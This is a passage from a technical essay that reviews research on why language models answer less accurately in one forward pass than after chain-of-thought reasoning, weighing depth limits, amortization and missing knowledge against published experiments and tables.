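Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a single pass through a transformer can compute only functions in TC0. Roughly, constant-depth circuits can do all the operations in one layer (weighted sums, averages over earlier tokens and a small network applied at each position). Stacking a fixed number of layers multiplies that depth by a constant, so it doesn't grow with the input.

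TC0 includes sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers, because most of the work in these tasks can be done in parallel. It also includes the letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues, on which direct answers were no better than guessing. A circuit can decide whether A occurs more often than B in $n$ letters by giving a majority gate two bits for each letter, one that is 1 if the letter is A and one that is 1 if it isn't B. More than half of the $2n$ bits are 1 exactly when A is ahead. So the failure on that task can't come from a lack of depth.

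Tracking shuffled cups is harder. Suppose someone rearranges five cups many times and lists each rearrangement, and the task is to work out where every cup ends up. Complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of rounds is enough for lists of every length, but the number needed grows slowly. A team can halve the list in each round by combining neighboring rearrangements in pairs, so a list of 1,000 takes ten rounds. Theorists expect no such shortcut for other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, for which the number of rounds may have to grow almost as fast as the problem.

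The theorem rests on assumptions that matter for real models:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit.
- The numbers inside the network have limited precision, with a number of bits that grows at most like the logarithm of the input's length.
- To conclude that a particular problem is out of reach, we also have to assume that the problem really lies outside TC0. For the cups, this is a standard belief about complexity classes, which the theorem doesn't prove.

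The first assumption causes the most trouble in practice, because a statement about inputs of unlimited length doesn't tell us where a given model starts to fail. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, works this out for a related theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which avoids the unproven belief about complexity classes. A transformer with $L$ layers, $H$ attention heads of dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision must fail at a certain task of composing functions one after another if

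$$H \cdot d \cdot p \leq n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the product on the left is 57,344. The guarantee of failure then applies only to prompts whose length is a number with more than $10^{34}$ digits. Problems in ordinary benchmarks are a few hundred or a few thousand tokens long. The theory thus describes a real type of limit, but it can't show that a wrong answer to a short word problem is an instance of it.

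### How written steps raise the limit

A model with 60 layers that writes ten tokens before its answer can run a chain of computation through 660 layers instead of 60, because each pass can build on the tokens already written.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth that writes $T$ intermediate tokens can evaluate any circuit with $T$ gates, even one in which every gate has to wait for the one before. Each token records the output of one gate. In each pass, the model looks up the recorded values that the next gate needs, computes that gate's output and writes it down. In this result the numerical precision is constant, but the size of the model's internal vectors grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

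The number of tokens a model writes before answering also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer gains little power if the number of tokens is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. A number proportional to the length itself is enough to solve the shuffled cups problem. If the number can grow like any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. The last two results require small changes to the standard architecture.

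A network can add depth without writing tokens, by feeding its internal states back into itself, as a looped transformer does. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain-of-Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares this approach with chain of thought. Each loop updates all positions at once, whereas a chain of thought grows by one token at a time, so looping needs fewer rounds for problems where much of the work can be done in parallel. But in a chain of thought the model samples tokens at random, which helps with tasks such as approximate counting, where a looped computation without randomness may do worse.

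Serial depth fits into the variational account of the single-pass shortfall, although it has sometimes looked like a competing explanation. If matching the model's reasoned answers takes more successive steps than one pass has, no amount of training will let a single pass match them. The function class is then too weak, as it was for the linear encoder on MNIST. The other possibility is that training fails to find a good function within the class. The theorems have no bearing on this, because they concern only which functions some setting of the weights could compute.

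### Filler tokens as a test

Filler tokens help separate the effect of more computation from the effect of more serial depth, since they add only computation. If the prompt ends with the numbers from 1 to 300, each of these tokens passes through all the layers, and the model can use the extra positions to work on parts of the problem. But because the tokens are fixed in advance, nothing the top layer computes at one position returns to the bottom layer at the next, so the longest chain of sequential steps in a 60-layer model is still 60 layers.

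Pfau, Merrill and Bowman studied this case in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They argue that adding any reasonable number of filler tokens leaves a transformer within TC0 but can still help with problems inside that class. They trained small transformers to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero, a task that suits filler because a network can check many triples at the same time. The transformers learned to solve hard versions of the task with a row of dots before the answer, and failed without the dots. They learned to use the dots only from demonstrations that split the work into parallel parts, not from ordinary step-by-step demonstrations.

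Earlier tests found no benefit from filler in language models released before 2024. Greenblatt found that filler helped newer models, and he got similar gains from repeating the problem. The table shows the accuracy of direct answers on his competition problems.

| Model | Problem stated once | With filler (counting to 300) | Problem stated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
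| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 22.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1% | 12.9% | 13.9% |

The content of the filler hardly mattered. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of pseudo-Latin. Accuracy did depend on the amount of filler, and very long filler often lowered it again. Greenblatt thinks models start to benefit from repeats once they pass a fairly sharp threshold of ability, and that the gain is then about the same for all of them, equivalent to solving problems that take a person 1.3 times as long.

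For Opus 4.5, filler closed 5.8 of the 45.4 points between direct answers and reasoning, or about an eighth. At least that much of the shortfall is not due to serial depth. The other seven eighths may not all be due to depth either, because Opus 4.5 presumably had no training in how to use filler, and the experiments with dots suggest that such training can determine whether filler helps. Filler can also make a model less accurate. On a separate set of generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53% to 68% when Greenblatt repeated the problem ten times, but fell to 32% with filler.

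It is also unclear which part of the work the extra positions help with. Both of Greenblatt's datasets contain a lot of arithmetic, and the gains were especially large on the generated problems, which are entirely arithmetic. Opus 4.5 improved from 47% to 59% on those problems with filler. Scores on word problems rose too, but filler could have helped only with the calculations in them.

Astra gained much more. With 500 filler tokens, its accuracy on the competition problems rose from 77% to about 89%, nearly what Opus 4.5 reached on almost the same problems with 12,000 tokens for reasoning. So when one model can reach a conclusion only by writing out its steps, a later model may be able to reach it at once, provided it has enough room to work in parallel. But Astra gained less than 4 points on difficult science questions, and ten filler tokens lowered its accuracy by 14 points on one benchmark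 with numerical answers.

### Does the shortfall grow with the number of steps?

If serial depth is the constraint, direct answers should get worse as problems need more successive steps, while reasoned answers should stay accurate. Kurtulush tested this on three models from 2024: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The models answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and 164 programming tasks, once directly and once after reasoning. Kurtulush preregistered the hypotheses, though some results for the smallest model were already known by then.

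Reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, but changed it by only 0 to 5 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Kurtulush had expected reasoning to lower accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but it didn't. The models already answered 69% to 95% of these questions correctly without reasoning, perhaps partly because they had seen the questions in training, so the result is weak evidence of how much computation the questions need.

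Kurtulush also reports a correlation of 0.66 between a benchmark's depth and the benefit of reasoning. But the calculation gives each benchmark one of only two depth values, so the correlation mostly reflects the contrast between multiple-choice questions and the rest. The comparison within each mathematics benchmark is more informative. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Kurtulush counted the calculations in each worked solution. For MATH, Kurtulush counted equations, which are a looser guide to how many steps must be done in sequence. The results for the 32-billion-parameter model are below.

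| Benchmark | Steps | Problems | Direct answer | After reasoning | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 43.7 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 41.0 |
| GSM8K | 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 73.5 |
| GSM8K | 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% | 85.8 |
| MATH | 1 | 231 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 42.8 |
| MATH | 2–3 | 336 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 57.4 |
| MATH | 4–6 | 175 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 63.4 |
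| MATH | 7 or more | 52 | 15.4% | 82.7% | 67.3 |

Longer problems could simply be harder in every respect, but then accuracy after reasoning should drop as well, and it barely does. Memorized answers don't explain the pattern either. When Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, the benefit of reasoning stayed between 60 and 65 points. (Kurtulush reports the same decline for the programming tasks, but those figures can't be right as they stand. The direct scores by depth imply an average of 16%, while the overall score for the same model is 62%.)

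Kurtulush's "direct" condition was looser than Greenblatt's. Kurtulush told the models to answer directly and capped the output at 32 tokens for most benchmarks and 64 for MATH. A cap of 32 tokens allows up to 32 passes, which is enough for a short calculation such as "12 × 4 = 48". If the models sometimes did such calculations, the true shortfall is larger than the table shows. The cap seems to have cut off few correct answers, because fewer than 1% of the direct answers outside programming were impossible to score. For the programming tasks the cap was 256 tokens, so the comparison there was between writing code at once and explaining it first. The smallest model did 29 points worse when it explained first, and Kurtulush does not say why.

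The design also can't separate the effect of written steps from that of extra computation, as Kurtulush acknowledges, because a model that reasons for hundreds of tokens gets both. Greenblatt's filler experiment comes closer to separating them. In that experiment, extra computation without written steps recovered only a small part of the loss in Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 is a different and much stronger model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

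The top rows of the table are hard to explain by depth. On GSM8K problems with a single calculation, the model was wrong almost half the time when it answered directly and almost never after reasoning. Its direct answers were just as accurate on problems with two or three calculations, so one calculation must be well within the depth of a single pass. Only 48 problems had a single calculation, and even those require the model to understand the story and choose the right operation. But the accuracy lost by answering them directly is about four fifths of the average loss for the whole benchmark. Depth can explain why direct answers collapse at four calculations or more. The loss already present at one calculation is more likely to occur because training never found a function that solves these problems in one pass, even though the network has enough layers to compute one.

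## Which conclusions does a single pass miss?

If both depth and training limit what a model can conclude in one pass, the training data should largely determine which conclusions it misses. We can test this because the rival explanations of the single-pass shortfall predict different errors.

### Three explanations and their predictions

An encoder can fit a rare input poorly in order to fit frequent ones better, as in the example with three inputs, and training doesn't correct its output for inputs that never appear. If direct answers come from something like an encoder, they should be good on common questions and poor on rare ones, even when both take the same number of steps.

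The shortfall also depends on how accurate reasoning is, and single passes produce each step of a chain of thought. Reasoning should therefore help most when a rare question breaks into common steps. Suppose a model without reasoning answers a common question correctly 90% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time. If each question breaks into two steps and the model gets each step right 97% of the time, reasoning reaches 94% on both questions, so the shortfall is 4 points on the common question and 64 on the rare one. But if the steps of the rare question are also rare, and the model gets each one right only 60% of the time, reasoning reaches 36% and the shortfall is 6 points.

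So the amortization account predicts the largest shortfalls on unusual combinations of familiar things. For a fixed number of steps, the shortfall should be larger for rare questions, for conclusions that combine facts rarely seen together in training, and for questions that differ in form from the training data.

If depth is the only limit, a model with enough layers for two successive steps should answer any two-step question, however rare, and fail at questions that need enough steps. But a model can memorize the answer to a question it has seen often, which replaces several steps with one lookup. Success on common questions is therefore compatible with a pure depth limit, even when they would otherwise take many steps. Failures on rare questions with only one or two steps are harder to explain.

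The simplest explanation is that the model never learned the fact. Writing out its reasoning won't supply the fact, so the direct and reasoned answers should both fail, with no shortfall between them. All three explanations can be true of the same model on different questions.

### Variables that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman, in *Why think step by step?*, argue that reasoning helps because training data is local. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but a page about France usually doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model can connect these facts by first writing that the capital is Paris.

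They prove a version of this for a chain of variables $Y_1, Y_2, \dots, Y_N$, each of which depends directly only on the one before. The training data contains only pairs of neighbors. The model $q$ minimizes

$$R(q) = H(p,q) + H(u,q),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, $p$ is the distribution of the training data and $u$ is the uniform distribution. The $H(u,q)$ term pulls all predictions toward equal probabilities. For neighbors, the best $q$ is a compromise, a mixture of the true conditional probabilities and equal ones. For two variables that never appear together, only the uniform term applies, so the best $q$ gives every value the same probability.

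The direct estimator simply reads off $q(Y_i|Y_j)$. The scaffolded estimator first samples values for the variables in between, one after another, then predicts $Y_i$, and averages the predictions over many samples. On average its estimate is also a mixture of the truth and equal probabilities, with some weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on the truth. Its squared bias is therefore smaller than that of the direct estimator:

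$$\text{bias}^2_{\text{scaffolded}} = (1-\lambda)^2\,\text{bias}^2_{\text{direct}}.$$

Prystawski and colleagues call this difference the reasoning gap.

Suppose three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, form a chain. Each is "yes" half the time, and neighbors agree 90% of the time. If A is "yes", the true probability that C is too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The direct estimate is 0.5, because A and C never appeared together. If the estimates for neighbors are 90% truth and 10% uniform, they are 0.86 instead of 0.9, and reasoning through B gives 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.76. This estimate puts a weight of 0.81 on the truth, and its squared bias is 0.004, compared with 0.102 for the direct estimate. Over ten links the weight would fall to 0.35, so reasoning still helps over long chains, but less.

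The theorem doesn't depend on the size of the network, because $q$ can be any distribution. The direct estimate is bad only because training never scored it. This corresponds to poor generalization to new inputs, one of the four causes of the gap in autoencoders. The theorem also assumes part of its conclusion, since the uniform term determines what the model does with unseen pairs. A real network might generalize to them, so we need experiments.

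Prystawski and colleagues generated Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with known probabilistic dependencies. Each net had 100 binary variables and 100 random links. In each of the ten nets they used, they picked the 50 pairs of unlinked variables that carried the most information about each other, and randomly chose 25 of these pairs to keep from appearing together in training. They trained a separate ten-layer transformer on a million samples from each net. Each sample listed the values of a few variables from one neighborhood of the net, with a fifth of these variables dropped at random.

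They compared four ways of estimating one variable from another:

- Direct prediction gives the answer at once.
- Scaffolded generation first fills in the variables that connect the two.
- Free generation lets the model choose which variables to write, until it reaches the target.
- Negative scaffolded generation fills in irrelevant variables, as a control.

On the held-out pairs, scaffolded and free generation were about equally accurate, and both were significantly more accurate than direct prediction. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help. In free generation, the variables the model produced on its own blocked every path of influence between the two variables in the pair in 70% of cases. Reasoning brought no substantial benefit when samples contained almost all the variables instead of a neighborhood. It also didn't help when the neighborhoods came from a different net, because the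 variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, so the model had no reliable steps to chain.

The other 25 pairs are the strongest evidence against a pure depth limit. They were also unlinked, and they came from the same random split, so the connecting paths should be about equally long. But these pairs had appeared together in training, and the mean squared error of the direct estimates was only 0.003 to 0.004. So the same network could estimate unlinked pairs accurately in one pass when the training data had included both variables together, and was much less accurate otherwise.

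The theorem's explanation of the failure is too simple, though. In the local conditions, the direct estimates for held-out pairs were almost as far from the target's overall frequency as the reasoned ones, so the network's input did affect them. Direct estimates stayed close to the overall frequency mainly when the neighborhoods were wrong.

Reasoning also reduced the training data needed. With free generation, a model trained on neighborhoods closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on nearly complete samples, including all the pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well when answering directly. This is a reason to leave some conclusions to reasoning, at least in small artificial worlds like these.

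### Joining two known facts

Researchers test language models on the same kind of connection with two-hop questions, in which you need the answer to one factual question to ask the next. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?"

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including GPT-4o, that were fine-tuned on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from ordinary training. Tests on real facts are harder to interpret, because the model may have seen the question's subject and its answer together in training. For example, if the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a text that mentions both her and the United States could suggest the answer. Yang,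 Kassner and colleagues, who give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested newer models on questions that join unrelated facts about chemical elements, US states, prizes and famous people. Always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. Two later models did much better, especially when given filler tokens that counted to 300.

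| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

No model was much above chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain, because Greenblatt couldn't turn off Gemini's reasoning and had to discard responses that contained reasoning. Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated these figures.

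Missing knowledge can't explain these failures. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 did even worse than Opus 4, yet it answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason.

The fall from two hops to four is what a depth limit predicts, and another of Greenblatt's tests supports it. Asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and somebody's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it was right 7% of the time. The model can look up the two numbers side by side, but finding the element has to wait for the sum. (The two sets of questions used slightly different facts.)

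Questions with the same number of hops can also differ in difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So it has enough layers for three successive lookups in a text. Recalling a fact from the weights may take more layers than finding it in the prompt, or the fact may be stored in layers that have already run by the time the model needs it. Familiarity also seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. On two-hop questions about facts that Greenblatt considered better known, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

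Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough, at least for smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asked for a birth year that took two hops to find. All models got the one-hop version right at least 99% of the time. On two hops, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first.

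### Why can't the model use a fact it knows?

Experiments that train small models from scratch can hold the number of hops at two and vary only the training data. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people and gave each a biography, a friend and an enemy. The models learned all the biographies. For one group of people, the training data also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, usually without naming the friend. For the other group, it contained only single facts.

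In one run, a Llama-style model correctly answered 77% of two-hop questions about people in the first group whose questions were not used in fine-tuning. It correctly answered only 1% of two-hop questions about the second group, although it recalled 99% of the single facts about them. Karmim and colleagues tried nine kinds of combined data, and none improved accuracy on the second group. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed near zero for both groups. The models seem to have stored particular combinations rather than learned a general way to combine facts.

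In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught an eight-layer transformer many single facts but used only some of them in two-hop training questions. The model could later answer a two-hop question if it had only seen the first fact alone, but when this was true of the second fact, its accuracy stayed near chance however long they trained it.

Zhang and colleagues traced this failure to which layers look up each fact. The network has identified the intermediate entity by layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. But when a fact appears alone in training, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only turn the result into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look it up themselves. They then made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, which made what the lower layers had learned available higher up, and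 the model succeeded on every kind of two-hop question. Sharing weights doesn't add layers, so the original network was deep enough to answer these questions but had learned the second fact in layers too low to use it for the second step.

This repair doesn't always work. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that ordinary looped transformers, which also reuse their layers, answered almost no questions whose intermediate entity was missing from the two-hop training examples. Two of their three variants, which pass the intermediate entity to the second loop as an input token, answered nearly all of them when training scored only the answers. When training scored every token, as in an ordinary language model, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the model still recalled both facts.

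A chain of thought gets around the problem in a similar way. Once the model has written "Paris", the name enters the next pass at the bottom layer, just as it would in a question about Paris alone. These experiments didn't include a run with reasoning, so they don't measure the shortfall directly. They show that, with the number of steps fixed, a model can recall single facts almost perfectly and still fail to answer directly because it lacked suitable examples.

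GPT-6 Astra has raised the limit further. Subramani tested it on 24 invented prompts in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026). In one series, the model has to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the person a city's airport is named after, and each version of the prompt uses one more fact than the last to identify the city.

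| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The last addition caused the largest drop. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so rarity doesn't explain that drop well. It looks more like Astra was running out of successive steps. This is a single series with 20 to 50 attempts per question, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Subramani suggests that looping, which Astra reportedly uses, may give the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. That would fit the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

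### Common and rare versions of a task

Rarity can also affect accuracy on tasks that have no facts to combine. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of equally complex tasks, one of which was more common on the internet. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. In the usual version of Pig Latin, a word game, it was right 42% of the time, compared with 23% for a rare variant.

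Accuracy also depended on how probable the correct output was. One task was to decode a cipher by shifting every letter back a fixed number of places. The procedure is the same for any sentence, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely English and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online than a shift of 13, it largely replaced the hidden sentence with a more plausible one, decoding "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

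A depth limit can't explain why a model does worse at shifting letters by 12 than by 13, because shifting by 12 takes no more steps. The harder question for the amortization account is whether reasoning removes the effect. If it does, a single pass falls further short on rare tasks than on common ones. If it doesn't, the effect is a general weakness of the model and is little evidence about single passes.

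In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same group repeated several of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. On the original versions of five tasks, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare variants, where earlier models had shown large differences. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters. But o1 was close to perfect on some tasks, which can hide a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens for the rare variants of two tasks. So reasoning probably reduces the effect of task frequency a lot, partly because the model does more computation on unfamiliar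 tasks. We can't be sure how much of the improvement is due to reasoning, because the comparison is between different models, not between one model with and without reasoning.

Reasoning did less to reduce the effect of the output's probability on accuracy. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. That gap of 45 points is larger than GPT-4's 38, but the ratio between the two scores fell from about four for GPT-4 to about two for o1.

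This makes sense if the same kind of learned predictor writes the chain. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may be biased toward likely text as it writes its reasoning, and toward lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. For example, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-R1 decoded a cipher, it repeatedly doubted its correct answer because the text "does not make sense in English."

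Better instructions for the written steps seem to help most on rare tasks. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B decoded shift ciphers well for the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and less well for the others. In its own tests, prompts with an explicit strategy improved accuracy more on the less common shifts, perhaps because they included instructions for wrapping around from one end of the alphabet to the other.

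### Similar errors in people

Psychologists have found that people reuse past inferences in a similar way. Gershman and Goodman asked people a series of questions about probabilities in which a simple question was sometimes part of a more complex one. In one version, people judged whether a soldier was loyal or a defector. When the simple question came first, people answered the complex one faster, and their answer to the simple question predicted their answer to the complex one. The order wouldn't have mattered if they had worked out every answer from scratch. An error in a stored result therefore carries over to later conclusions, as a mistake in a chain of thought does.

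This kind of reuse is more flexible than an encoder's, because people combined a stored answer with new inference. Karmim and colleagues' models, by contrast, had learned all the parts but couldn't combine them without being trained on combinations.

The limited recognition model proposed by Dasgupta and colleagues makes errors more like those of a single pass. If evidence was seldom informative in training, the model learns to give it little weight, and so underweights it when it is informative. Suppose that 95% of blood tests are uninformative, while the other 5% multiply by nine the odds that a patient clears a drug slowly. A learner that can't treat the two kinds differently, and fits a single average change, will shift the log-odds by 0.05 × log 9, or 0.11, after every test. An informative test should raise a probability of 10% to 50%, but this learner will raise it to only about 11%.

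GPT-4's apocalypse sentence looks like the same error, with a strong expectation about what English sentences look like and too little weight on the letters. Dasgupta and colleagues also apply their theory to belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The resemblance between the human and model errors suggests, but doesn't establish, that they share a mechanism.

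### Recalling a single fact

None of the explanations so far easily explains why reasoning helps models recall single facts. Recalling a single fact doesn't require combining facts or following a sequence of steps that could exceed the network's depth.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the original text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, with two wordings for each direction. For example, the two directions could be "Where did Oasis play their first show?" and "Which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club?"

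GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, so missing knowledge accounts for few of their failures. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that reasoning-trained models couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that weren't encoded, which fits the prediction for missing knowledge.

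Since every question takes one step, the study also tests the effect of rarity. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| Facts | Encoded | Encoded facts known directly | Known with reasoning | Gain (points) | Share of failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% | 11.3 | 73% |
| Rare | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% | 20.1 | 55% |

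The shortfall is almost twice as large for rare facts, as the amortization account predicts. But the model had more room to improve on rare facts, and reasoning corrected a smaller share of its failures on them. We should expect both if rare facts are harder to reach through reasoning as well as in one pass.

Without reasoning, GPT-5 also recalled fewer of the encoded facts when the question reversed the direction of the original text (74%) than when it followed it (83%). Reasoning cut this difference from 9 points to 2. Models did not have this difficulty when the reversed questions were multiple-choice, so the connection was stored and the problem was in producing the answer. Changing the wording of the question made no significant difference.

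In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why writing helps. In one of their two question sets, 90% of the questions needed only one step. They found no sign that the more complex questions benefited more from reasoning, though there were too few of these for a precise comparison. They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with direct answers to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching the model into reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole gain.

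Gekhman and colleagues connect the gain from repeating a phrase to the idea that extra tokens get around the depth limit of a single pass. But the phrase is filler, so the gain can't come from extra serial depth.

Meaningless text recovered only part of the benefit of reasoning, and the rest seems to come from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name if it answered directly but the right one after listing the kings. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the gain, as measured by the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was right. Filler text of similar length did considerably worse.

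One plausible interpretation is that the related facts put an unusual question in a more familiar context. Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding does something similar by showing the model the text in which the fact probably first appeared during training. If that interpretation is right, the chain changes the input to one on which the learned function works better, rather than breaking the question into easier steps. This is compatible with an amortization account, though nobody would have predicted it from the idea of common steps alone.

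It matters whether the related facts are correct. On the harder set of questions, 41% of chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26% of chains with at least one false fact. Part of this difference arises because chains for hard questions contain more false facts, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question.

Models may not yet be good at reasoning to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, point out that training for reasoning has concentrated on mathematics and programming. Adding an instruction to think step by step improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by just over one point on two sets of trivia questions, but didn't help with mathematics. Further training also improved recall. A model's ability to write a useful chain of reasoning thus seems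 to depend on what it was trained on, much as its direct answers do.

### Predictions and results

| Prediction | Amortization | Depth limit | Missing knowledge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the number of steps fixed, the shortfall is larger on rarer questions | Yes | No | No | Mostly supported. Reasoning adds more points on rare facts but recovers a smaller share of failures, and it doesn't remove the bias toward likely outputs. |
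| The shortfall is larger when training never combined the facts or variables | Yes | No | No | Strongly supported in small models trained from scratch. The evidence from large models is less direct. |
| The shortfall is larger when the question differs in form from the training data | Yes | No | No | Mixed. Reversing a question matters, but rewording it doesn't. |
| Direct answers get worse with more successive steps, even on familiar facts | Not by itself | Yes | No | Supported, but the limit also depends on the architecture and on whether the facts are in the prompt. |
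| Reasoning doesn't help when the model lacks the fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely supported, but such cases are a minority of the best models' failures on Wikipedia facts. |
| Reasoning helps recall a single known fact | Only if it makes the context more familiar or adds useful computation | No | No | It does help. The reason is only partly understood. |

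## Can training put the results of reasoning into a single pass?

The most direct test of whether the single-pass shortfall is an amortization gap is to train a model to give, without reasoning first, the answers it reaches by reasoning. If it is, this training should shrink the gap, but least on questions unlike those in the training data and on those whose answers one pass can't compute.

If the training works, it shows that the network could represent a good function all along and ordinary training hadn't found it. Failure would tell us less, because the cause could be too few layers, too little data or a poor training method.

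### Search and intuition in Go

Board games are a good place to start because the fast and slow answers are both well defined. The fast answer is the move a network picks after one pass over the position, and the slow answer is the move a search picks after examining many continuations. The rules determine who wins, so we can measure how well each plays.

DeepMind (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop:

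1. The network takes a position and outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win.
2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations from the position. It favors moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
3. The number of times the search visited each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi_a$, which are usually much better than $p_a$. The program draws its move from these.
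4. Training adjusts the network to bring $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to the game's actual result $z$.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games, which makes the search stronger too.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the training loss for one position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

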